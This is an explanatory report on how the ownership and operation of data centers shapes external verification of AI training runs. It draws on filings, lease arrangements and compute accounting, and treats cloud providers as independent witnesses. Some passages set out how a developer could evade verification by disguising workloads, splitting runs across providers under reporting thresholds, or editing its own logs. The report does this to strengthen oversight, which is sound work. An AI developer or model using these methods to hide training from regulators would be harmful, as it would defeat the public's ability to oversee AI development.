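# How ownership of data centers affects external verification of AI training runs

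## The parties to a training run and what an outside verifier checks

External verification of AI training is a check by an outsider on how a company trained an AI model. Regulators want these checks because some laws attach duties to models above a certain size, and rival states might want them before agreeing to limits that neither would accept on trust. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists four methods: audits by people, software records that are hard to falsify, evidence from the hardware, and protection for whistleblowers.

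Most proposals for verifying training runs begin with compute, meaning the quantity of computation used or the capacity to perform it. Large numbers of chips are harder to copy or hide than data and code, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that a single manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. The company under examination may own the data center, the chips and the records of what the chips did, or it may rent all of this from somebody else. Whether this affects what an outsider can find out depends on which parts of the operation the company controls.

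### Training runs and where they happen

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. In training, a program repeatedly passes text or other data through the model, measures the error in the model's predictions, and adjusts the parameters to reduce that error. A training run is the computation that produces or substantially changes a model, and its size is the total number of arithmetic operations.

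Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes two stages of training: pretraining on text, then reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant. When EU legislators drafted the AI Act, pretraining took 90 to 99% of the total computation, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Later stages and the generation of artificial training data can now use significant amounts too, which makes it harder to say where a run begins and ends. Under EU law, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) count all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer privately generates 100 samples of training data and keeps the best 10, the Commission counts the computation behind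 all 100. It excludes safety tests and experiments whose only product is what the researchers learned. A run defined this way can span several clusters and many months, so a verifier who watches only the largest cluster may miss part of it.

Training takes place in data centers, on AI accelerators, which are specialized chips such as Nvidia's H100. A cluster is a group of these chips on a fast network; each chip handles a share of the work and exchanges results with the others. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, reports that Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,384 H100s and that xAI's cluster in Memphis reached 100,000 in July 2024. It is no longer safe to assume that a large system is trained on chips in one place, though *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) described this as a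 requirement. *Training Compute Thresholds* already allows for runs that a developer spreads over distant sites.

### Six roles

Six parties can have a hand in a run, though one company may fill several of the roles or nearly all of them.

- The building owner holds title to the hall and, through a lease, can set terms for who enters it.
- The chip owner bought the accelerators and has the purchase records, which show how many there are and of what type.
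- The facility operator runs the site day to day. Its staff have physical access to the machines: they replace failed parts, read the power meters and could attach a sensor or take one off.
- The cluster administrator controls the software that assigns jobs to chips and logs their use.
- The model developer writes the training code, chooses the data and knows which computations went into which model.
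- The chip designer, such as Nvidia, Google or Huawei, decides what evidence a chip can produce about its own state, and typically approves the low-level software that the chip will accept.

"Owning a data center" can refer to any of the first four, and they give very different powers. A landlord who owns the building may know nothing about the jobs run inside it, while an administrator who owns none of the facility may have a complete log of them. The administrator's role can also be split between two parties. In a typical cloud contract, as Heim and colleagues describe it, the provider looks after the building, firmware and network, while the customer controls its own code, data and user accounts. The provider can see how many machines the customer had and for how long, and often how heavily they were used, but by design it does not inspect the code or data.

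### Four arrangements

The roles combine in four common ways. A developer can rent from a cloud company, which sells time on its machines to many customers. It can lease a dedicated site, which a third party operates for that developer alone. It can own and operate a site itself. Or the developer can itself be a hyperscaler, a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft that operates very large data centers and rents out computing.

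| Role | Renting from a cloud company | Leasing a dedicated site | Owning and operating the site | Hyperscaler training its own models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building owner | Cloud company or its landlord | Third party | Developer | Hyperscaler or its landlord |
| Chip owner | Cloud company | Third party or developer | Developer | Hyperscaler |
| Facility operator | Cloud company | Third party | Developer | Hyperscaler |
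| Cluster administrator | Cloud company and developer, in layers | Usually the developer | Developer | Hyperscaler |
| Model developer | Customer | Tenant | Developer | Hyperscaler |
| Chip designer | Outside firm or cloud company | Usually an outside firm | Usually an outside firm | Outside firm or hyperscaler |

These types are simplified, and actual deals mix them. Leasing varies the most, because the tenant may own every chip in the hall or none. Vertical integration, in which one firm both develops models and controls the facilities used to train them, is therefore a matter of degree.

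Heim and colleagues use the term "compute provider" for any firm that makes computing available for AI, including one, such as Meta, that supplies mostly its own staff. They define it this broadly so that a company can't escape a rule by labeling its use "internal". But calling such a firm a compute provider does not create a second company with its own records, which many verification proposals rely on.

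### Prover, verifier and witness

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) borrow two terms from computer security. The prover makes a claim, and the verifier checks it. An independent witness is a third party that holds records of the prover's activity and does not share the prover's interest in hiding a violation.

A cloud company is an obvious choice to corroborate a developer's account of a training run. The UN Scientific Advisory Board outlines a scheme in which a developer notifies a government before a large run, and the compute provider confirms the notification before granting access to its machines. Erben and colleagues consider a provider's data useful because it means a regulator need not rely on the developer's word, but they warn that this advantage may shrink when the two firms are closely integrated or are the same company.

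Who counts as independent also depends on who the prover is. Baker and colleagues allow the prover to be a government that answers to other governments for the private companies on its territory. A domestic cloud company might testify freely against a customer but be unwilling, or legally unable, to testify against its own state. To work out who is to blame for a violation, they suggest requiring cloud providers to report what they find, so that a provider's silence would be evidence of its complicity. When the developer runs its own site, there is no separate cloud provider to apply this test to, unless the host government does the reporting.

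A verifier may want to know three things, and each makes different demands on the prover.

An outside verifier checks, among other things, whether a declared training run produced the stated model from the stated data and code, using the stated number of operations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses repeating part of the run in a data center that both sides trust and comparing the results.

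A verifier may also check that known machines did nothing undeclared, which requires accounting for the chips' time. Operators might keep a register of workloads and show that enough of the available chip-hours went to something other than a large run. A sensor might also do some of this checking. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measured the current flowing into a chip and fitted a statistical model to permitted work only. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained prohibited training. Who runs the site matters, however, because if the operator secretly trained a model during the reference recording, the monitor could miss later training without any sign of failure.

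The verifier still needs to know whether hidden machines exist, which logs from a known site cannot show. To look for them, Erben and colleagues suggest using satellite images, energy data, public announcements and chip sellers' records of large sales.

Baker and colleagues add the separate goal of testing whether an accurately declared run also obeyed the rules, for instance on what data it may use. They point out that a verification regime is roughly as strong as its weakest part, since a prover who wants to cheat will exploit the easiest gap. Perfect monitoring of one data center achieves little if the prover has another that nobody knows about.

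### Attestation, thresholds and inspection

In attestation, a chip uses an internal key to sign a statement about which hardware and software are running. The verifier can check the signature remotely. Some current chips, including the H100, have a trusted execution environment, a protected area meant to keep code and data safe from the machine's other software. How far the verifier can trust the signature depends on what someone with physical access to the chip can do to it.

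A reporting threshold is a quantity above which the law requires a report. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10^25 operations, and a 2023 US executive order, no longer in force, set one at 10^26. The developer is normally the first to count the operations.

Inspection means that people examine machines, records or staff. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log all their computing in chip-hours and that auditors test the logs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. A developer can give outsiders access to its own files, but it may need consent from a landlord or an operator to let them into the building.

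### Counting the operations

Compute accounting, the estimation of how many operations a workload or customer used, rests on one formula, which both the European Commission and Erben and colleagues give:

operations = chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform per second. Utilization is the fraction of that speed the run achieves. According to Erben and colleagues, it is typically between 20% and 60% for language models, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for earlier steps to finish. Large runs usually last two to four months.

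Take a run of 10^26 operations over 90 days at 34% utilization. The European Commission uses a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second for an H100. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so one chip performs

989 × 10^12 × 0.34 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.6 × 10^21 operations,

and 10^26 divided by that figure is about 38,000 chips. Heim and colleagues print around 60,000 for the same chip, duration and utilization. They do not give the peak speed behind their number, which would have to be about 630 trillion operations a second. With the Commission's figure, 38,000 is the right answer.

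The number of chips depends heavily on the assumptions. The run needs 65,000 chips at 20% utilization and 22,000 at 60%. Using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones roughly doubles the peak speed, which roughly halves the chip count if utilization holds, because the European Commission counts all operations equally, regardless of precision. The Commission accepts estimates within 30%. For a given peak speed and utilization, the product of chips and hours is fixed, here at about 83 million chip-hours, so a developer can use fewer chips over a longer time.

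A second method estimates the number of operations from the model's size and the amount of training data. For most language models, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. For Llama 3.1 405B, this gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, within about 6% of a more detailed calculation. Erben and colleagues propose that regulators ask for both estimates and treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a violation. A smaller gap is weak evidence, because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. The comparison also would not catch a developer that falsified both sets of inputs consistently.

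The number 10^26 has also become less useful as a marker of the most advanced work. Kaplan reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than that. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, called this bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute, and relayed a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply pointed out that "most" still allows the largest models to have used more. The change is a bigger problem for a 10^26 threshold than for verification in general, because half that amount still takes about 19,000 H100s for 90 days, and Baker and colleagues aim their methods at anything that occupies thousands of chips for months.

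Different parties hold the inputs to the hardware formula. The chip owner knows how many chips there are and how fast they can run, the operator knows when they drew power, and the administrator knows how busy they were. Only the developer can say for certain which of the chips' operations belonged to which model, so the total for a cluster is an upper limit on any single run within it. In a rented cluster, the cloud company can supply the number of chips, their type and the hours from its own billing records, which Heim and colleagues judge very hard for a customer to alter. At a site the developer owns and operates, all these figures come from the developer, unless the verifier can get a count from the chip seller or a meter reading from the power supplier.

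## Who owns, operates and uses the computers: filings, leases and chip counts

A US company must file a registration statement, known as an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it can sell shares to the public. The AI developer Anthropic filed one in 2026, and so did SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. These S-1s, and announcements and filings by the companies' landlords and lenders, show who holds several of the roles in a training run. In one very large deal, Anthropic rents computers from SpaceX that xAI built for its own use.

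### What Anthropic rents

Anthropic owns very little of the computing it uses. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) compares the $482 million the company spent on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 with its $8.9 billion in operating expenses for compute and infrastructure. By June 30, Anthropic had also signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not yet begun.

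Part of the capacity comes from ordinary cloud contracts. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic must spend at least $110.0 billion at Amazon by April 2036, $114.5 billion at Google by July 2033 and $44.9 billion at Microsoft by May 2033. A week after the first filing, Anthropic raised the Google figure to $121.3 billion. It owes these minimums "regardless of actual usage", so the payments are evidence of the capacity it reserved. A verifier would need the providers' logs to learn how much of it Anthropic used.

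Anthropic calls its newer approach Anthropic Direct. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that partners secure the land, power and buildings and then manage the sites, while Anthropic leases the computing from them for $125.2 billion over five years. Global Data Center Hub reads the S-1 slightly differently and says Anthropic leases the chips directly and puts them in dedicated halls that someone else runs. On that reading, the chips and the building can have different owners. The $125.2 billion may then be mostly for chips, because Anthropic's equipment leases from Broadcom, a chip company, also run for five years, while some of its power and data center contracts run for 20.

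Forlini also dates the first Direct contracts to around September 30, 2026, which looks like an accounting date. In November 2025, Anthropic announced custom-built sites in Texas and New York with Fluidstack, a data center developer. The first Direct facility opened in 2026.

One site can involve five or more companies. Lockwood lists River Bend, in Louisiana, among the Fluidstack projects with a confirmed link to Anthropic. Hut 8 is the landlord under a 15-year, $7 billion lease, Google backs the deal financially, and Entergy supplies the electricity. The first hall is due in the second quarter of 2027, as part of an initial 245-megawatt phase.

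The chips in such a hall may belong to another party. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute*, investors led by funds that Apollo manages committed $34.5 billion of debt to finance more than 1 gigawatt of TPUs, which are accelerators designed by Google. A company set up for the purpose owns the TPUs and leases them to Anthropic, and Broadcom supports $30 billion of the debt in case of default. Such a company's purchase records could help a verifier count chips, but the company exists to hold an asset and pay lenders, so it has no obvious reason to know what the chips compute.

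Anthropic gained another landlord in August 2026, when the asset manager Macquarie (2026) announced Theseus Infrastructure. Theseus will develop and operate data centers and lease them to Anthropic under long-term agreements. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, and funds that Macquarie manages will own Theseus. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*, points out that the partners gave no sites, sizes or dates. Dina says the halls are for Anthropic alone, but the announcement calls the company the "anchor tenant", which allows for other tenants. If another tenant shared a building, the building's electricity meter would no longer measure Anthropic's consumption alone.

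It is less clear how far Anthropic wants to run sites itself. In June 2026 it planned to lease and operate its own data centers, according to *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says*, a Baltimore Star account of reporting by The Information. Under the arrangements it has since made public, partners operate the sites, so staff from outside Anthropic would handle the machines, although a lease could still give Anthropic's employees wide access to them.

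### Which total to believe

Press accounts of Anthropic's commitments differ by hundreds of billions of dollars. At the end of 2025, by Global Data Center Hub's reading, the company had $54.6 billion in purchase commitments and $50.2 billion in leases that had not yet started. Six months later the two figures were $265.6 billion and $321.4 billion, so Anthropic signed most of these contracts during 2026. Forlini reported that the company signed $417 billion of computing deals on December 31, 2025, but that date can't be right, because the year-end commitments and leases total only about a quarter of that sum.

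Forlini's total of $542 billion to $567 billion includes an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031, which Anthropic leaves out of its table of commitments. Vaughan, in *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint*, counts $530 billion of data center leasing deals. Anthropic's first S-1 left the grand total blank. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic filled it in on November 2, at $895.4 billion. The November 10 amendment raised it to $900.9 billion. The minimum commitments to Microsoft, Google and Amazon come to $276.2 billion, less than a third of that total.

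Even the correct total for Anthropic's compute commitments is a poor guide to which machines exist. *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that only $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) counts $213.8 billion in arrangements that one side can end or that still depend on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals.

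Plans for a site also change before the chips arrive. Anthropic took over a 1.35-gigawatt project in West Virginia after Microsoft withdrew, according to Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO*. Developers can also add capacity quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term commitments. A verifier using last year's list of sites would miss some of these changes.

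### Colossus: from private cluster to rented one

xAI built its Memphis cluster, Colossus, to train its own Grok models. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent capacity there, and at a second site called Colossus II, to Anthropic. The price was $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, according to the passage of SpaceX's S-1 that Willison (2026) quotes. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst note, gives the size of the deal as more than 220,000 GPUs (the type of accelerator that Nvidia makes) and more than 300 megawatts. By October the two companies had expanded the agreements to as much as $120.5 billion. Zinner expects the monthly bill to reach about $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026.

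The change created a second set of records, although the chips and their owner stayed the same. While xAI trained Grok on Colossus, one company was the developer, chip owner and operator. SpaceX now has a customer to bill, so it has a commercial reason to record what capacity it delivered and when. Whether it would give those records to a verifier depends on its incentives as both supplier and competitor.

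Colossus II is harder to classify because SpaceX said in its May filing that it was training Grok 5 there while also offering capacity to outside customers. An outside observer using satellite images or monitoring the power supply could estimate the site's total activity but could not tell Anthropic's share from xAI's. SpaceX could distinguish them because it has to know which machines it rented out.

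Either side can also cancel each agreement on 90 days' notice after its initial period, which ends in January 2027 for one and March 2027 for the other. If all 220,000 GPUs were only as fast as an H100 and ran at 34% utilization, they would complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 16 days. A tenant could finish several runs of that size during the notice period and leave. The logs would remain useful only if a law or contract required SpaceX to keep them.

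### OpenAI, Meta and Google

OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025 and rented most of it. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 and plans to have 5 in 2026 and more than 15 in 2028.

Meta comes closest to being a developer that owns and operates its own sites, but it does not own everything it uses. Dina reports that Meta moved $279 billion of data center leases off its balance sheet, so an outsider who looked only at the property Meta owns would miss a great deal of capacity.

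Google is a hyperscaler that trains its own models on chips it designs. It also rents those chips to Anthropic, owns shares in the company and, according to Dina, guarantees $44 billion of rent on buildings it will not own. Such a guarantee gives Google a financial interest in a site without making it the operator. Google's financial interests in Anthropic affect how independent it would be as a witness.

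| Developer and site | Closest arrangement | Chip owner | Facility operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic at Amazon, Google and Microsoft | Renting from a cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company |
| Anthropic at Colossus | Renting from a cloud company | SpaceX | SpaceX |
| Anthropic Direct | Leasing a dedicated site | Companies that lease out chips | Partners |
| Anthropic at Theseus (planned) | Leasing a dedicated site | Not announced | Theseus |
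| OpenAI, most capacity | Renting from a cloud company | Mostly cloud companies | Mostly cloud companies |
| xAI at Colossus II | Owning and operating, with outside customers | SpaceX | SpaceX |
| Meta | Owning and operating, with large leases | Mostly Meta | Mostly Meta |
| Google | Hyperscaler training its own models | Google | Google |

### Counting owners and counting users

Epoch AI estimates that five companies hold about two thirds of the world's AI computing. A ranking by use would look different. The GPUs that Anthropic rents at Colossus, for example, count toward SpaceX in a ranking by ownership and toward Anthropic in a ranking by use. Neither Google nor Anthropic formally owns the TPUs that Apollo's investors financed.

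Researchers can start with chip sales to estimate who owns the computers, because only a few firms sell advanced accelerators. To estimate who uses them, researchers also need to know the rental contracts, which companies disclose unevenly. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors traced Anthropic's suppliers through the suppliers' own filings. It found a multi-year deal with the cloud company CoreWeave, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, in a press release but not in any of CoreWeave's SEC filings.

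Where nobody publishes a chip count, electrical capacity gives a rough one:

chips ≈ total power ÷ power per chip

PitchBook's figures for the SpaceX deal are 300 megawatts and 220,000 GPUs, or about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, which is enough to power the chip and a share of the cooling and networking. At that rate, OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts would supply about 1.4 million chips. The estimate would be 1.9 million at 1 kilowatt per chip and 950,000 at 2 kilowatts. It also depends on whether "capacity" means machines that are running or power that a company has reserved for later.

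An estimate that uncertain is good enough to show that OpenAI could carry out a run of 10^26 operations, which takes about 38,000 H100s for 90 days. But it is too imprecise to check whether OpenAI has declared all of its chips, because a cluster big enough for the run would be less than 3% of 1.4 million, which is smaller than the margin of error. A verifier would need serial numbers or sales records to find a gap of that size.

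### What a filing leaves out

These documents do not show who has administrator access to a cluster, who keeps its logs and for how long, or which programs ran on it. The closest information in Anthropic's S-1 is a breakdown of its compute bill. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of the $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. Research and development can include training runs, failed experiments and safety tests, and the European Commission counts only some of that work toward a model's total compute. A single figure for six months also cannot show how much computing went into any one model.

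The SEC also does not vouch for the numbers. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries a notice that no regulator has ruled on the document's accuracy or adequacy. Investors can sue over false statements, which gives a company good reason to report its finances carefully. This provides weaker assurance about the number of operations in a training run, which the S-1 was not meant to report.

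When a developer rents computers, outsiders may be able to compare both parties' accounts of the deal. Anthropic and SpaceX each had to describe their agreements to investors. Both accounts give a 90-day notice period, and the larger sums in Anthropic's later filing fit with the deals the companies added after May. When Google trains a model in its own data centers, there is no such contract to disclose.

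### Control without title

Landlords, lenders and cloud companies hold title to nearly everything Anthropic uses, and partners run its dedicated sites, so Anthropic is not integrating in the sense of owning its facilities. It is gaining control in other ways. Its partners build halls to its specifications, and it reserves buildings early so that it can choose the chips later. It has also guaranteed up to $500 million of one data center company's power contract, which helps that company secure electricity for its site.

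The most important kind of control for verification may be control over scheduling. Anthropic has built what it calls a "proprietary orchestration layer", which, according to Forlini, assigns jobs to chips across its cloud providers. Each provider can count the machines it supplied, and Anthropic warns investors that its suppliers may "gain insight" into its computing needs, but no single supplier can see the whole schedule. If Anthropic pretrained a model on one provider's chips and did the reinforcement learning on another's, each would have records of only part of the run. A regulator would have to combine the providers' records or rely on Anthropic's account of how they connect.

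SpaceX, by contrast, owns the chips and runs the sites, but a competitor now decides what much of the equipment computes. Judging control by legal ownership would give the wrong answer for both companies.

Dedicated leases also affect what a verifier can learn from a landlord's records. If the rent is fixed, the invoice shows that a hall was available but not whether the chips were busy. Fuel costs, by contrast, vary with consumption. Some of Anthropic's planned sites will generate electricity from natural gas on the premises, and Anthropic will bear the fuel costs under contracts with no cap, so whoever runs the generators should have a regular record of how much power the site drew. That record would not distinguish training from serving customers, but a verifier could use it to test a claim that the chips had been idle.

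## The cloud provider as an independent witness: analysis of incentives and records

When a developer rents computers, the company that owns them has its own records of the deal and reasons to keep them accurate. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues made the first full case for using those records to regulate AI. Governments already rely on private companies to help enforce rules. Airlines must check passengers' identities and turn some away, and banks must keep records and report suspicious payments. Cloud companies could act as similar intermediaries between regulators and AI developers.

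### Four roles for a provider

Heim and colleagues give the cloud provider four roles: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer. Outside the cloud, how much of each role remains depends on who operates the site and who administers the cluster.

As a securer, the provider protects models and data from theft, a job it shares with the customer. Heim and colleagues judge that good practice on both sides stops most opportunistic attackers but not state-backed hackers. This role remains in all four arrangements. A developer that runs its own site, or a hyperscaler training its own models, has just as much reason to prevent theft, and at a leased site the operator handles physical security while the tenant usually secures the software. But securing a site gives outsiders no information about how a developer trained its model, and a well-guarded private site may be harder for a verifier to inspect.

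Cloud companies already keep records of their customers and how they use the machines, in order to send bills, detect fraud and maintain equipment. After an accident, investigators could use these records to find out who trained the system involved. At a dedicated site, the operator still has records of power and repairs, but the tenant usually has the job logs. A developer with its own site may keep equally detailed logs for its engineers, but it has no outside customer who could dispute a bill. Hyperscalers offer a partial check because they bill outside customers for some of their capacity. A verifier who knew the total capacity and could confirm those bills with the customers could calculate the maximum capacity left for the hyperscaler's own models.

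In the verifying role, the provider checks a customer's claims against how the customer used the chips. A customer might claim, for example, that it trained several small models rather than one large model that it would have had to report. The operator of a dedicated site could make only a rougher comparison, from the power the hall drew, unless the tenant shared its logs. When a developer runs its own site, the same company makes the claim and checks it. A hyperscaler could have one division check another, but both answer to the same executives.

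An enforcer refuses or withdraws access to computing power. Cloud companies can already cut off a customer's account, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board's notification scheme depends on their ability to refuse access. The operator of a dedicated site could cut the electricity, but it would be shutting out its main or only tenant, and the lease might forbid it. When a developer or hyperscaler trains in its own data center, no separate provider can cut it off, so a regulator would need authority over the company itself or over its supply of electricity or new chips.

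### Who holds the records

Heim and colleagues sort the available records into five kinds, drawing on published privacy policies and six interviews with cloud companies held between October 2023 and February 2024. These sources are good evidence of what providers collect, but weaker evidence of how reliable the records would be if a customer were determined to deceive. The last column of the table extends their list to a developer that is its own provider.

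| Record | Holder when the developer rents | Can the customer falsify it? | Holder when developer and provider are one firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity: names, addresses, payment details | Cloud company | Yes, much of it | No separate customer to identify |
| Billing: number and type of chips, hours of use | Cloud company | Very hard or impossible | The firm, if it keeps internal accounts |
| Cluster power and network traffic | Cloud company | Only by changing the workload, probably at a cost in efficiency | The firm; an outside utility may have the site's total power |
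| Chip-level use: how busy the processors and memory are | Customer and some cloud companies | Only by changing the workload, probably at a cost in efficiency | The firm |
| Code and data | Customer | Yes; the cloud company normally has no copy to compare | The firm |

Billing records are the most useful to a verifier, followed closely by power and traffic records. A customer could disguise training by using unusual number formats, sending extra traffic to outside networks or leaving some of the chips' capacity idle, but each of these tricks wastes computing. If a disguise cut the useful work per chip-hour by 20%, a run that normally takes 83 million chip-hours would take about 104 million.

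A company that owns the site and keeps the logs could cheat without this expense by training at full efficiency and editing the log afterward. There would also be no separate cloud provider to act as a witness.

Renting does not always give the provider a full view either. Cloud companies often run their own software, called a hypervisor, beneath the customer's operating system, and can use it to measure how busy the chips are. In a "bare metal" rental, the customer is responsible for all the software on the server. The provider still controls the network and can measure power and traffic, but it may have no direct reading from the chips. A bare-metal rental can therefore resemble a leased site in the chip-level records available to the provider.

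Heim and colleagues also recommend recording how fast a customer could compute, as well as the total computation it used. Suppose a developer rented 38,000 H100s from each of three companies in turn and trained for 30 days with each company. Each company would count about 3.3 × 10^25 operations, well under a threshold of 10^26. But each would also know that the customer had enough chips to cross the threshold in 90 days, so it would have reason to ask where the work began and where it went next.

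### Know-your-customer checks

A cloud company is a poor witness if it doesn't know who its customer is. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that cloud companies, like banks, be required to establish who a client is before doing business with it. US cloud companies had no such duty at the time, even for customers renting advanced AI chips.

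Under the proposal, the provider would collect a customer's registration documents, the names of its directors and the identities of the people who ultimately own or control it, and ask what the computing was for. The provider would then count the customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of a set threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access. The provider would report customers that fit a high-risk profile, such as those whose source of money was unclear.

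A customer could cross the threshold without using that much computation in any single training run. Egan and Heim say that a developer's total use could be two to four times the computation in the training run, because development involves repeated refinement. A customer whose total reached 10^26 operations might therefore have used only 2.5 to 5 × 10^25 in its largest run. A provider's report is better treated as a reason to question the developer than as a finding against it.

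*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a developer refused by one provider can spread its computing over several providers or countries. Heim and colleagues reply that each new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computation as the last. If the threshold is just above the largest existing models, a developer training a next-generation model would need more than ten providers to keep its computing at each one below the threshold.

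This reply works for a run of 10^27 operations when the threshold is 10^26, but not for a run of 1.5 × 10^26, which two providers could split so that each stays below the threshold. Using several providers also no longer looks suspicious, since Anthropic does so for ordinary commercial reasons.

Providers would have to combine their records to catch a training run divided among them. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggest a shared platform like the ones banks use against fraud, along with twice-yearly reports of the total operations each customer used. Egan and Heim warn that US antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors, although US authorities have accepted it for cybersecurity threats. They also mention private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they share without revealing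 the rest of their lists.

Some data centers now have a more immediate reason to know their customers. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), since November 19, 2026, US export rules have required a license for advanced chips when the exporter knows they will go into a data center that provides significant computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries.

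Identity checks add little when a developer uses its own data center, because a regulator that knows about the site probably knows who owns it. Egan and Heim say it could be desirable for large technology companies to monitor their internal computing and keep similar records. They leave the details to further research and expect the US government would probably need new legal authority to require this. Such a rule would give an investigator records to examine, but the company under investigation would have written all of them.

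### Reasons to stay silent

A provider with excellent records may still prefer not to share them. When the provider and the developer are the same firm or close partners, Heim and colleagues see "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", since both profit from rapid progress in AI. A single firm could give a false account without needing a partner's agreement, although some of its employees would have to know.

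The largest cloud companies are close partners of their customers. In January 2025 the FTC, a US competition regulator, published a staff study of three partnerships involving more than $20 billion in investment: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. The FTC found that the cloud companies received rights to equity and a share of revenue, as well as certain rights of consultation, control and exclusivity. A penalty large enough to reduce Anthropic's value would therefore cost Amazon and Google money too.

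Anthropic's minimum rental payments weaken a cloud provider's financial incentive to stay silent about a violation. Anthropic owes them however little it uses, so a provider that reported a violation could still collect them, unless the penalty left Anthropic unable to pay.

Competition creates the opposite incentive. All three cloud companies develop their own AI models, as does SpaceX, so they may be eager, perhaps too eager, to report a customer that competes with them. The customer also has good reason to negotiate a contract that limits what the provider can record. A verifier should give more weight to items it can check, such as invoices and chip counts, than to the provider's opinion of what the customer was doing.

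Financial independence alone has not made companies report their customers. US banks were separate companies from their clients and had a legal duty to report large cash transactions from the early 1970s, but regulators did not enforce it before 1985, and Egan and Heim describe compliance in those years as low. In 1985, a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reporting and more evasion by customers.

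In a more recent case, in 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, one of them an executive, with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the men allegedly set up non-working replica servers with serial-number stickers in place of equipment that had already gone to China. If the charges are true, people at a supplier helped deceive inspectors about where its products were.

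Avellar and Grunewald see the same weakness in rules that rely on a company to report its own large customers, because a company that wants to avoid scrutiny can leave a customer out. They would have the government compare the reports with export licenses and shipment records to find omitted customers. They also concede that most of their methods rely to some degree on documents from the exporter or chip owner, who could falsify them.

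### The promise not to look

Cloud companies promise not to access customers' data without permission, except to keep the cluster working or when the law compels them to. This is good for customers, but it means a provider normally can't tell a regulator what data went into a model or whether the developer tested it for safety.

*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites an argument that requiring cloud companies to check their customers' identities (know-your-customer rules) is incompatible with privacy regulation. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, argue that checks on direct buyers of very large amounts of computing would place almost no privacy burden on consumers. Such checks could rely on records the operator already has. European privacy law also protects individuals much more strictly than companies.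 The privacy objection therefore seems manageable if the checks cover only a few corporate customers, though those customers' trade secrets would still need protection.

A trusted execution environment might eventually allow a customer to prove a fact about its code or data without revealing the rest. Heim and colleagues cautioned that nobody had fully validated these methods for commercial use. The same technology can also prevent the provider from seeing the customer's data. A regulator would then depend less on the cloud company's honesty and more on the security of the chip.

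### Remedies when the witness is not independent

Heim and colleagues propose several remedies for when the provider and developer are one company or close partners. They begin with extra outside scrutiny and a whistleblower program. In the longer term, they suggest making an operating license or access to advanced chips conditional on compliance, and requiring enough independence between providers and customers. Governments could also use antitrust law to limit the closest partnerships. They add that developers with their own data centers may need to be inspected directly, and compare the problem to that of corporations that run their own banks.

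Whistleblowing can work in any of the four arrangements, because each needs people to operate the machines and prepare the reports. Egan and Heim suggest paying whistleblowers, as the US does for tips about money laundering. A leased site may have an advantage, since staff at two or more companies could notice something wrong. But a small group that controls the logs might be able to falsify them without the technicians knowing.

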